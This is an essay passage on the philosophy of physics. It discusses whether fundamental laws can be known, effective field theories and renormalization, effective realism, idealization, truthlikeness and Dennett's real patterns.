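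Almost all strings of two million bits have no program shorter than a million bits, by the counting argument, but the axioms can't prove this for any particular string. Stronger axioms can raise the limit but not remove it. Similarly, no general method can prove that a physical law, together with its initial conditions, is the shortest description of a long record of observations.

A law can be exactly true without being the shortest possible description. For example, repeating an entry in the table for Rule 30 makes the description longer but doesn't change any prediction. Someone may also have the shortest description without being able to prove that it is the shortest.

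Chaitin's theorem does make it hard to show that there is no law. Wolpert combines it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose some beings simulated a universe in this way and then lost the key. The simulation would still be accurate, and life inside it would seem normal. To the beings running it, the data would look like random noise that followed no law, even though a short program was producing it. By Chaitin's theorem, they could not prove that no such program existed.

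Wolpert adds that the laws of our universe might look like pure noise from outside, and that we could not tell. This claim is about how the universe would look to someone without the key, so it is no reason to doubt the regularities we observe from inside, such as the dates of eclipses.

It is also easier to confirm a law that has been found than to show that there is none. If a thousand-bit program prints a million-bit record, the record has a short description, and anyone can check this by running the program. By the counting argument, a million random bits would almost never have a description that short.

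### Being right and knowing it

Suppose a physicist watches a world of cells and concludes that it follows Rule 30. A rival proposes the same rule, except that a cell takes the opposite color whenever the 60 cells to its left are all black. In a randomly colored row, about one cell in 10^18 meets this condition. If they watch a million cells for a million steps, they have less than one chance in a million of seeing a case that would decide between the two rules. One of them may have the exact law, but their observations will almost certainly fit both.

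The physicist can say that the simpler rule is more probable. If stating the exception takes 20 more bits, a prior like AIXI's, which halves the weight for each extra bit, makes the rival's rule about a million times less probable from the start. This is a good reason for confidence if simplicity is a guide to truth, but the observations don't establish that it is. When two theories make the same predictions in every case, as Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds do, even unlimited observation can't determine which is true.

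How much this matters depends on what knowledge requires. If it requires ruling out every alternative, the physicist doesn't know the law, but by that standard nobody knows that the sun will rise tomorrow either. Most philosophers accept that a person can know something from good but inconclusive evidence. By that weaker standard, if the world does follow Rule 30, the physicist may well know its fundamental law exactly.

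This physicist can see individual cells. An inhabitant of a Rule 110 world would consist of an enormous number of cells, and its senses might respond only to large patterns. It could still do good science, because the patterns in such worlds can have laws of their own. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* mentions that researchers have found a complete and self-contained model of the large-scale behavior of Rule 54. An inhabitant with a model like that could predict how patterns move and collide without suspecting that cells exist.

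## What do physical theories of limited range say about the fundamental level?

Particle physicists may be in much the same position as the inhabitant of a Rule 54 world, except that they suspect something lies beneath their best theories and have a method for estimating how much it could affect their predictions. The method produces effective theories, which apply only within a stated range of scales, where physicists can estimate the theories' errors.

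### Newton's law with corrections

According to Newton, a mass M causes an acceleration of GM/r² at a distance r, where G is a constant. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, allows for the possibility that this law fails at short distances by adding corrections that depend on some fixed short distance r₀:

acceleration = (GM / r²) × (1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + ...)

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on have to come from measurement. The distance r₀ is the size to which the mass would have to shrink to become a black hole, about three kilometers for the sun. Mercury is about 58 million kilometers from the sun, so r₀/r is about one part in 20 million. The square of that is so small that the second correction hardly matters.

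The first correction makes an orbit turn slowly. If a₁ is 3, Mercury's orbit turns by the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's law fails to explain. An astronomer in 1900 could have worked out from Mercury's orbit that a₁r₀ is about nine kilometers, and then correctly predicted how much the orbits of Venus and Earth turn. These calculations would not have required or suggested the idea of curved spacetime.

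Close to r₀, all the corrections are about equally large, so a prediction would require infinitely many measured numbers. The corrected law itself therefore indicates where it stops being usable. Rivat considers this the distinctive feature of effective theories. Newton's original law gives no such indication, so astronomers could discover its limits only by comparing it with observations.

### How short distances drop out

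The Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, is a quantum field theory. A field has a value at every point of space and time, and particles are disturbances in fields. To calculate how likely two particles are to scatter off each other, physicists add up contributions from every way the fields could vary in between, including variations over very short distances. Shorter distances correspond to higher energies, and one gigaelectronvolt (GeV), roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ meters. Without a limit on the energies, nearly all of these sums are infinite.

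The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed around 1970, deals with short distances in steps, which Fraser (2018) describes in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*. Physicists first choose a cutoff Λ, the highest energy they include, for example by replacing continuous space with a grid of points so that nothing can vary over less than the grid spacing. They then choose a lower energy and add up only the contributions from energies between it and Λ. These contributions change the theory's constants, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of their interactions. The resulting theory has a lower cutoff but makes the same predictions about low energies.

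A row of black and white cells shows how changing a constant can make up for missing detail. Suppose each cell has a 90 percent chance of matching the cell to its left, and an observer keeps only every second cell. Two neighbors in the shorter row match if the color changed twice between them or not at all, so the chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The same kind of law, with 82 percent in place of 90, describes the remaining cells exactly. Removing every second cell again lowers the chance to about 70 percent.

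In a quantum field theory, lowering the cutoff usually also creates new kinds of interaction. Fraser's example is a field φ whose law contains the terms m²φ², λ₄φ⁴, λ₆φ⁶, λ₈φ⁸ and so on without end. Physicists could never measure infinitely many constants, but nearly all of them hardly matter at low energies. Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, explains why using particle physicists' units, in which every term must be an energy to the fourth power and φ is an energy. So λ₄ is a pure number, λ₆ is a number divided by an energy squared, and λ₈ is a number divided by an energy to the fourth power.

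If the physics near the cutoff determines these constants, λ₆ should be roughly 1/Λ² and λ₈ roughly 1/Λ⁴. In a collision at energy E, their effects are then about (E/Λ)² and (E/Λ)⁴. At a thousandth of the cutoff energy, that is one part in a million and one part in a trillion. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski showed that these effects still fade at low energies even though interactions change one another's strengths in complicated ways, at least if the interactions are weak. Theories that differ greatly near the cutoff therefore become almost indistinguishable far below it, apart from the values of m and λ₄.

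*Scientific Realism Made Effective* (Williams 2017) describes a world that is a grid at the smallest scale, with points 10⁻³⁵ meters apart. A grid violates the symmetries of relativity. For instance, a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn but not after a turn of ten degrees. At 10⁻¹⁵ meters, about the size of a proton, the effects of these violations are scaled down by a power of 10⁻²⁰. Such a world could therefore look smooth in every experiment people can do.

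A few constants, including the energy of empty space, are very sensitive to physics at short distances. If physicists estimate this energy by adding up contributions up to the highest energies at which they expect quantum field theory to work, they get roughly 10¹²⁰ times the value that astronomers infer. Their other predictions don't suffer, because they can use the measured value, but nobody knows why it is so small. The standard account is still missing something about how large and small scales are related.

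### Fermi's theory of the weak force

In 1933 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. In his theory the four particles meet at a single point and interact with a strength set by one constant, G, which is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared. Physicists later applied the same idea to the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that decays into an electron, a neutrino and an antineutrino.

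In the Standard Model, the muon does not decay at a single point. It turns into a neutrino and a disturbance in the field of the W boson, a particle with a mass of 80.4 GeV, and the disturbance then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W's contribution to the calculation is proportional to

g² / (M² − q²) = (g² / M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + ...),

where g is the strength of the W's interactions, M is its mass, and q² measures the energy and momentum that pass through it. The first term on the right is Fermi's theory, with G equal to g²/(4√2 M²). In muon decay, q is at most the muon's mass, 0.106 GeV, so the next term is at most

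(0.106 / 80.4)² ≈ 0.0000017,

or about two parts in a million. The term after that is about three parts in a trillion.

Fermi's theory works for muons because the W is heavy. Almost any other heavy particle with the same pattern of interactions would have worked as well, so we can learn little about the W from the theory. The constant G depends only on the ratio of g to M, so a W with twice the mass and twice the interaction strength would give the same value. Even a perfect measurement of the muon's lifetime would not distinguish that W from the actual one, because physicists use the lifetime to determine G.

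Low-energy experiments did provide some clues. At collision energies of several hundred GeV, Fermi's theory gives probabilities above 100 percent, so physicists knew that something new had to appear below that energy. They found the W in 1983 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Experiments in the 1950s had also shown that the weak force treats left and right differently, and the W's interactions have the same asymmetry. Symmetries and their violations often carry over from one level to the next, even when the size and number of the particles change.

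Physicists now treat the Standard Model as an effective theory. In its original form, neutrinos have no mass, but experiments have shown that at least one has a mass of about 0.05 electronvolts or more. The simplest correction that would give neutrinos mass predicts a mass of (246 GeV)²/Λ times an unknown constant, where 246 GeV is the energy associated with the Higgs field and Λ is the energy scale of the new physics. If this is the right explanation and the constant is about 1, Λ is around 10¹⁵ GeV. That would be a clue about physics far beyond the reach of any accelerator, but many different theories lead to the same correction.

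Physicists often use the renormalization group to explain why their best theories are renormalizable, which means that a finite number of measured constants is enough to make all the predictions finite. Ruetsche points out that Fermi's theory fits awkwardly with this explanation, because it is not renormalizable and its interaction is of the kind that should fade at low energies. A plausible answer is that the interaction does fade, which is why the weak force is weak, but that it still matters where no stronger force produces the same effect. Electromagnetism and the strong force cannot turn a muon into an electron and two neutrinos, so this decay happens only through the weak force.

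She also questions the step that makes the interactions fade. Physicists make each constant a pure number by multiplying it by a power of the current cutoff, and the interactions fade because that cutoff changes. A fixed cutoff would remove the units just as well, but then the interactions would not fade. This may be a gap in the explanation of why successful theories are renormalizable, but it hardly affects the reliability of Fermi's theory. The strength of his interaction at energy E is about GE² under any convention, so it is a quarter as strong at half the energy.

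### Believing what short distances don't affect

Williams and Fraser have based a form of scientific realism on these methods. Williams complains that philosophers of physics usually ask what the world would be like if a theory were true in every respect and at every scale. When physicists expect a theory to fail at short distances, he would rather ask what the world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true. His position, effective realism, is to believe the parts of a successful theory that stay the same when the short-distance details change, and to withhold belief from the rest.

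He takes his test from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who called something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In the early twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin used very different experiments to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, so he concluded that molecules were real.

Williams applies the test to fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks. If physicists put a theory of one kind of fermion on a four-dimensional grid in the most direct way, the equations describe sixteen kinds. More careful methods isolate the fifteen extra "mirror" fermions in a term proportional to a power of the grid spacing. The details of this term depend on the method, but every method gives the same original fermion. Williams therefore believes in the original fermion and regards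 the other fifteen as artifacts of the mathematics.

Effective realists also believe in things that are not fundamental. Quarks cannot separate by more than about 10⁻¹⁵ meters, and over longer distances physicists observe only combinations of them, such as protons. Williams argues that describing only the states of individual quarks could not explain how two protons scatter. Someone who believed in quarks but not protons would leave out the particles that experimenters use.

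Fraser sees effective realism as an answer to Stanford's demand that realists say in advance which parts of current theories will last. Newton could not tell which parts of his theory of gravity would survive, but particle physicists can use the renormalization group to identify features of the Standard Model that hardly depend on undiscovered physics at high energies. Fraser compares this to fluid mechanics, which wrongly treats water as continuous but accurately describes how it flows.

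### If the next theory is of a different kind

The renormalization group compares quantum field theories with one another. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), Ruetsche argues that this only shifts the pessimist's doubt from whether people have imagined the right theory to whether they have imagined the right kind of theory. If the successor to the Standard Model isn't a quantum field theory, a survey of quantum field theories may show nothing about which parts of the Standard Model will survive. Fraser acknowledges this problem, especially for a future quantum theory of gravity. The thesis *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the survey by appealing to evidence from physics.

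Rivat's corrections to Newton's law suggest another reply. If a new theory makes slightly different predictions at large distances, physicists can usually adjust the corrections of the old theory to match. Einstein's theory replaces the force of gravity with curved spacetime, yet a correction to Newton's law with a length scale of nine kilometers captures its effect on the planets' orbits. So the Standard Model will very probably keep working at the energies where physicists have tested it, even if they replace it with something they can't yet imagine. But the correction did not save the idea that gravity is a force. Ruetsche's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that the next theory will keep today's entities than against the claim that it will keep today's predictions.

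### What exactly to believe in

Rivat thinks effective realists have trouble specifying what they believe in. The Standard Model describes fields with a value at every point, which means infinitely many values in any volume, however small. Almost all of these values describe variation over distances too short for the theory to be reliable. Rivat concludes that a realist should not believe in continuous fields, even as approximations, because a field on a grid has more in common with a field on a slightly finer grid than with a field that has infinitely many values.

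The alternatives also have problems. The evidence fits grids with many different shapes and spacings, so it gives no reason to believe in any particular one. Changing the cutoff also generally mixes the states of different kinds of particles. Fraser's preferred candidates are correlations between a field's values at widely separated points. These also vary somewhat with how physicists set up the low-energy theory, and an instrumentalist could accept them as a summary of possible measurements. Rivat suggests that realists should treat statements about continuous fields as true or false only relative to a range of scales.

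He may be asking for more precision than belief requires. A hiker can believe in a mountain without knowing exactly where it ends or whether rock is continuous. In the conference talk *Renormalisation and Realism* (Vienna, June 2026), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield makes the general point that an object can exist objectively even if it isn't fundamental and our language for it is vague.

In *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, Ladyman and Lorenzetti agree with Rivat that something is missing. Van Fraassen, who thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things, could use effective theories just as Williams and Fraser do. They argue that a realist must also believe that the world has an objective structure of possibilities and necessities, which determines what would happen under various conditions. Protons and mountains, for example, are "real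 patterns" in this structure. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions about new cases and can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. The gliders in the Game of Life would qualify.

On this view, what exists depends on the scale. There are mountains at the scale of kilometers but not at the scale of atoms. The philosopher Juha Saatsi objected that effective realists would have to believe both that gravity is a force, as in Newton's theory, and that it isn't, as in Einstein's. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that the two theories describe different scales. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because Einstein's theory also applies to the solar system, where it is more accurate than Newton's. It seems safer to believe that planets accelerate at nearly the rates Newton calculated and to give up the idea that a force is responsible.

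### Is effective realism new?

Worrall and others had already recommended believing only parts of successful theories. Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms* distinguishes a conservative version of effective realism, which continues this tradition, from a radical one. A conservative thinks that a theory's equations have a fixed literal meaning and uses the cutoff to decide which of the resulting claims to believe. A radical uses the cutoff to work out what the equations mean. For example, the equations for a fermion on a grid, read literally, describe sixteen particles. A conservative must explain away fifteen of them, while a radical denies that the theory describes sixteen particles at all.

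Dougherty's main example is quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, whose predictions have been correct to one part in ten billion. If physicists simply remove all the field variations above some energy, the probabilities of the possible outcomes no longer add up to 100 percent. This happens at every energy, whereas Fermi's theory has a similar problem only at high energies, where physicists don't rely on it.

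The theory has many equivalent descriptions of the same electromagnetic field, much as a hiker can measure heights from sea level or from the valley floor. These descriptions can contain different amounts of high-energy variation, so the crude cutoff treats them differently. A conservative can reject the cutoff as incoherent, but then has to wait for a new version of the theory with only one description of each state. A radical can solve the problem by counting the rules that connect equivalent descriptions as part of the theory and adapting them to each energy scale. Dougherty prefers the radical approach, although he admits that its account of meaning needs more work.

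His example also complicates the advice to believe whatever does not depend on the choice of cutoff. In quantum electrodynamics, some cutoffs give the wrong physics, so effective realists need a reason to exclude them in advance.

Butterfield admires effective theories but considers them "old news" for scientific realism. He thinks Williams attacks a straw man, because neither realists nor the philosophers Williams criticizes ever needed to assume that a theory is true at all scales. He also rejects the pessimistic induction, arguing that careful scientists have always separated what they had established from what they only conjectured, and that very little of what they established has turned out to be wrong. A fundamental theory would have to cover all distances and energies, and Butterfield thinks there has never been a serious candidate.

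This is too generous to the scientists of the past. Maxwell was careful, yet he wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that a material substance undoubtedly fills the space between the planets and the stars. He had no way to calculate which of his beliefs were unsupported by the evidence for his equations. As Butterfield himself emphasizes, physicists can now often calculate where a theory is likely to break down, and this gives realists a better guide than caution alone.

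### Is there a fundamental level?

Beneath the Standard Model there may be a final theory, or there may be an endless series of effective theories, each accurate over its own range of scales. An endless series might seem to make precise prediction impossible, since every level would add its own errors. But suppose each level belongs to energies a thousand times higher than the one above it, and its effects shrink as the square of the energy ratio. The total correction to our predictions is then about

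10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁸ + ... ≈ 0.000001000001.

The accuracy of current physics is no evidence for or against a lowest level, because infinitely many deeper levels would hardly affect us more than a single one would. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2003 that the history of science does not settle the matter either. Physicists have repeatedly found smaller parts inside things they had considered indivisible, but this does not show that they always will.

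A theory without a built-in limit is not necessarily final. Newton's original law of gravity contained no sign of its limits. In quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, the force gets weaker at shorter distances, and the mathematics seems to remain consistent at arbitrarily short distances. But the theory leaves out gravity, so physicists do not expect it to be true at all scales. Some physicists hope that a theory of gravity could also remain consistent at very short distances, with the strength of gravity settling at a fixed value, a property called asymptotic safety.

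Butterfield considers what would justify believing that spacetime is continuous at every scale. In 1981, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved a theorem implying that, under reasonable conditions, some theories of fermions cannot work on a grid without extra mirror fermions, which nobody has observed. Butterfield thinks a realist should conclude that spacetime is a continuum if physicists were sure that these conditions hold, that the theory fits all the evidence, that it conflicts with no other theory, and that no conflict would appear at smaller scales. The last requirement is the hardest to meet because nobody can test those scales. He also mentions the stranger possibility that there are no precise physical facts below some tiny distance.

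When physicists call the electron fundamental, they usually mean that experiments have found no parts in it, down to distances of at least 10⁻¹⁸ meters. That claim is very well supported over this limited range of scales. It is a much stronger claim that the electron has no parts at any scale. One experiment could refute this, but no number of experiments could check every scale. Evidence could still support it indirectly, if a very successful theory implied that nothing smaller can exist. In string theory, for example, collisions between strings cannot reveal anything smaller than the strings themselves, although even that would not quite show that nothing smaller exists.

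If there is no lowest level, there are no fundamental entities on which everything else depends. There could still be fundamental laws, if some laws hold at every level or describe how the levels are related. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, for instance, do not assume a lowest level, but they consider the world's structure of possibilities fundamental because it does not reduce to objects and their properties.

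The row of cells with the 90 percent rule shows how a law can hold without a lowest level. The row could have come from a finer row with a chance of 94.7 percent, that row from an even finer one, and so on forever. No row would be fundamental, but the same formula, p² + (1 − p)², would give each row's chance from the chance p in the next finer row.

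## Can a model that leaves things out be true?

If a row of cells had no lowest level, every description of it would leave out infinitely many finer rows, but the 90 percent rule could still be exactly true of the row it describes. This conflicts with step 4 of the argument, which infers that because a model discards detail, it is not the exact truth.

### Omission and distortion

The statement "the gas in this bottle is at 300 kelvin, within one degree" omits almost everything about the gas, including what kind of gas it is, but it is exactly true if an accurate thermometer would read between 299 and 301 anywhere in the bottle. By contrast, "this ramp is frictionless" is false of every real ramp. The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022) makes the same distinction in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, where she writes that every representation omits something but that distortions falsify.

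The same equation can omit something in one use and distort it in another. A student who ignores friction calculates that a block on a 30-degree ramp accelerates at 4.9 meters per second squared. That figure is correct for the contribution of gravity alone, but it is too high as a prediction for a wooden block with a friction coefficient of 0.2, which accelerates at only 3.2. Similarly, a JPEG is not an exact copy of the original photograph, but someone who concludes from it that the car is red may be right.

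A margin of error can turn a false statement into a true one. No real room has exactly the same temperature everywhere, so it is false that sound travels through the room at exactly 343.2 meters per second. But if the temperature of dry air varies between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees Celsius, the speed varies between about 342.9 and 343.5, so "between 342 and 344 meters per second" is true throughout the room. Elgin cites the philosopher Paul Teller, who argues that a statement cannot be both true and perfectly precise, and concludes that people have to treat the air as uniform to say something true. The range is true without that assumption. Giving a margin for a whole theory is harder, since physicists may not know how wrong it is under untested conditions. Effective theories help because they come with estimates of their own errors.

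Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, makes a further distinction. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the original one. His example is an object that falls from rest through a thin medium such as air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance, its speed after a time t is

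v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − ...

The first term, gt, is an approximation. If k is 0.01 per second, gt is half a percent too high after one second and 33 percent too high after a minute. If a physicist instead imagines a second object falling in a vacuum, that object is an idealization, and gt describes it exactly.

The difference matters because the imaginary system may have the wrong properties. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But an infinitely long ellipsoid of this kind is a cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation for very long ellipsoids, but treating them as cylinders would give the wrong ratio.

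Physicists often treat a gas or a crystal as infinitely large. Norton shows that an infinite chain of weights joined by springs can start moving without any cause, which violates the conservation of energy and never happens in a finite chain. In his view, physicists who use the renormalization group to study boiling and similar changes need only the value a quantity approaches as a finite system grows, not an infinite system. If so, some apparent falsehoods about infinite systems are inexact statements about large finite ones, and a margin of error can make those statements true.

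### Falsehoods that help people understand

Elgin thinks that useful distortions do more than save effort, because their inaccuracy reveals something that an accurate description would obscure. She calls them felicitous falsehoods. For example, biologists often treat a population as infinite. In a real population of 100 animals, a gene variant with a frequency of 50% will typically shift up or down by about 3.5 percentage points in one generation by chance. In an infinite population these chance effects disappear, so any remaining change must have another cause, such as natural selection.

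Some models add things that don't exist. Maxwell represented the electromagnetic field as spinning vortices separated by small idle wheels. He didn't believe in the wheels, but they helped him apply what physicists knew about mechanical systems to electricity and magnetism.

Elgin also describes a model of a dripping faucet that treats the water, just before a drop breaks off, as a one-dimensional line unaffected by gravity. The model explains why drops of different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that someone who could calculate every detail of every drop still wouldn't see that gravity is irrelevant at that moment, or that the pattern is general. This seems too strong, because such a person could repeat the calculation without gravity, or for oil instead of water, and notice that the shape stays the same. The false model provides this knowledge with less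 calculation, though a limited mind may have no other way to reach it.

Philosophers disagree about what the false parts of a model contribute. Michael Strevens argues that they show which details make no difference. Gas molecules are not spheres, but a model that treats them as spheres correctly conveys that their exact shape doesn't affect how pressure depends on volume. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, objects to veritism, the view that explanations must be true or approximately true, on the grounds that it doesn't explain why scientists keep using simple models when they have more accurate ones. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. Physicists also have a longer equation, to which they can add as many corrections for the forces between molecules as they like. They still use the ideal gas law, Potochnik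 argues, because it reveals a pattern found in many different gases.

A veritist could reply that the short equation is easier to use and usually accurate enough. But neither side's position in this dispute supports step 4. Potochnik accepts that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, and that an idealized model can be true of a pattern even when it is not strictly true of the things that follow the pattern. For example, air at room temperature and ordinary pressure obeys the ideal gas law to within a tenth of a percent, even though its molecules have size and exert forces on one another.

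### Measuring closeness to the truth

Scientific realists usually claim only that successful theories are approximately true, so they need to explain what "approximately true" means. For example, the solar system has eight planets. "There are nine" is false, but it seems much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Karl Popper was the first philosopher to try to define this kind of closeness.

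Popper defined theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, no false consequences that B lacks, and at least one more true consequence or one fewer false one. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* opens with the proof. One half of it shows that adding a truth to a false theory also adds a falsehood. Suppose theory B is that there are nine planets, which is false, and theory A adds that Mars has two moons, which is true. A then implies a falsehood that B does not, namely "there are nine planets and Mars has two moons".

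Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. Suppose B is the claim that there are nine planets and that Mars has five moons, and A is only the claim that there are nine planets. Going from B to A removes the mistake about Mars, but it also removes a truth. The statement "either there are not nine planets, or Mars has five moons" is true, because there are not nine planets, and it follows from B but not from A.

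Closeness to the truth can't be measured by counting only a theory's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do. By that measure, a false theory would get closer to the truth whenever someone added a claim it didn't already imply, however absurd. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than the false claim "there are nine planets".

Tichý suggested counting errors about basic features instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one error, while a forecast of cold, dry and still weather makes three. This gives sensible results, but Miller objected that they depend on the language. He defined two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. People could describe the same weather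 by saying whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan:

| Weather | In Miller's language | Errors in ordinary language | Errors in Miller's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

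The best false forecast in ordinary language is the worst in Miller's. Someone who grew up with Miller's words could call ours artificial combinations of simpler ones, just as we might call his, since weather is rainy exactly when it is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither hot nor Minnesotan.

One reply is that the two languages don't express the same claims, because they differ about which possibilities are next to each other. This avoids a contradiction, but it means that speakers of the two languages could respond to the same evidence in equivalent ways, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

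A better reply is that some features belong to the causal structure of the world and others don't. Rain makes streets wet whether the weather is hot or cold. In Miller's language, the same rule would be that streets get wet when it is hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan. The extra complication is evidence that rain is the better feature to count. Such evidence would be much harder to find for the basic features of a physical theory.

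Miller's objection affects closeness to the truth, but not truth itself. Switching between the two languages doesn't change which of the weather descriptions are true. So realists can avoid much of the problem by saying which claims they believe and with what margin of error, instead of calling a whole theory approximately true.

### Are patterns real?

If some features describe the world better than others, there may also be a test for which things exist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed one while discussing whether beliefs are real. He used pictures made of 900 dots, in which black and white blocks form a row of bars. A program had changed some of the dots, apparently at random.

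A dot-by-dot list of such a picture, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, is shorter. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, describing the bars no longer makes the description shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the picture shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

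By this test, gliders in the Game of Life are real, and so are much larger patterns. Gliders and similar objects can form a universal computer, perhaps ten trillion cells in size, that could play chess. Someone who recognized it as a chess player could often predict its next move by looking for a good one, which is far easier than calculating every cell. Dennett thinks we use beliefs and desires in the same way. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can predict that he will duck, because he sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit him. We don't need to trace any signals through his nerves.

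Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both make money by betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Dennett sees no need to decide which pattern is the real one. His view is reasonable as long as Jones claims only that his pattern holds most of the time. If Jones also claimed that nobody could predict the exceptions, Brown's success would prove Jones wrong.

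A short description is not enough to make a pattern real in any interesting sense. If a million people each toss a coin a hundred times, about one will begin with 20 heads in a row. That person's record can be described more briefly than most, but the run of heads doesn't help predict the next toss. The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett also proposed projectability, or usefulness for predicting new cases, to separate real patterns from spurious ones.

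In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross made projectability a requirement for a pattern to be real. They also required the pattern to carry information that no simpler pattern provides, which rules out pointless objects such as "a glider plus the empty cell three places to its left". They applied the test to everything, and their view is a form of structural realism in which even electrons exist only as real patterns, as beliefs and gliders do.

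Dennett's criterion also seems to require a lossless description, but most useful models are lossy. In Shalizi and Moore's example of a cubic centimeter of argon, stating the energy takes 33 bits and shortens the rest of an efficient description of the microstate by at most 33 bits, so the total doesn't shrink. Yet the energy is one of the most useful things to know about the gas. Dennett could answer that people sometimes want to ignore the noise rather than transmit it. But then whether a pattern counts as real depends partly on which details people want to keep.

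His account also has a tension between what exists and what anyone can recognize. He defines a pattern as something an observer could recognize, but he also accepts descriptions that nobody can find. The program that changed his dots used a pseudorandom generator, so in a large enough picture, the program and its seed would still be a short description of the whole even if half the dots were wrong and the bars were completely invisible.

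Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for his purposes, and that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs are related to physical processes. In the Game of Life, anyone can work out from the rule why a glider moves, but nobody can yet explain a person's beliefs from physical processes in the same way. Still, people knew that temperature was a good guide to how gases behave long before they knew about molecules, so a missing explanation is not evidence that a pattern isn't real.

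### Is there a reality behind the models?

shminux, whose essay compared Newton's laws to a lossy compression, finds even this too realist. In online discussions, shminux has defended a kind of instrumentalism in which models exist to predict observations and we should assume nothing about where the observations come from. Even seeing a cat involves several layers of modeling, because the brain constructs the cat from nerve signals, and light rays are a simplified description of something else. The layers currently end with the Standard Model, but only because physicists don't know how to continue. shminux argues that belief in an underlying reality encourages the hope of a perfect and complete model, and that this hope has failed many times.

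Another participant asked what our models have been converging to, if there is no reality behind them. shminux denied that they converge to anything, arguing that every new model raises more questions than it answers. But models can keep getting more accurate without ever being complete, just as explorers can keep improving their maps of a coastline. A third participant pointed out that one can consistently believe both that reality exists and that nobody can describe it perfectly. So the failure of past attempts at a final theory is not evidence against a reality behind the models.

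Instrumentalism also has trouble explaining why people who work independently get the same results. If two surveyors who have never met measure a mountain and their figures agree to within a meter, the obvious explanation is that the mountain exists and has a certain height. Failed predictions raise a similar question. Le Verrier had an excellent model and expected a planet near the sun, but astronomers didn't find one, so something other than the model determined what they saw. shminux can consistently refuse to explain any of this, but then the surveyors' agreement looks like a coincidence. The case for some kind of reality is therefore strong, but it leaves open what that reality is like at the deepest level.

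Van Fraassen's position, constructive empiricism, is more moderate than shminux's. He takes scientific theories literally, so a theory that mentions electrons is true only if there are electrons. But he thinks science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. To accept a theory is to believe it is empirically adequate, which a person can do without deciding whether electrons exist.

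Van Fraassen calls something observable if people could perceive it without instruments under the right conditions. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut close enough could see them, but an electron is not, because people can see only the trail of droplets it leaves in a detector. Critics object that this boundary depends on human eyes. Creatures whose eyes worked like electron microscopes would count viruses as observable, and it seems strange that they would believe in viruses while we remain undecided on the same evidence. Van Fraassen accepts that the boundary depends on human biology, since he is asking what science can tell us.

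Even the claim that a theory is empirically adequate goes far beyond the evidence, because it covers every observable event, past and future, including rocks falling on planets that nobody will ever visit. So a constructive empiricist already believes many things that nobody has checked, and needs a reason to stop at things too small to see. Van Fraassen's reason is that believing in electrons adds risk without making the theory any easier to test. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the belief is unjustified. It also has nothing to do with how much a theory leaves out, so a constructive empiricist can agree that a theory that omits most of the world might be literally true.

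### Could reality consist of its models?

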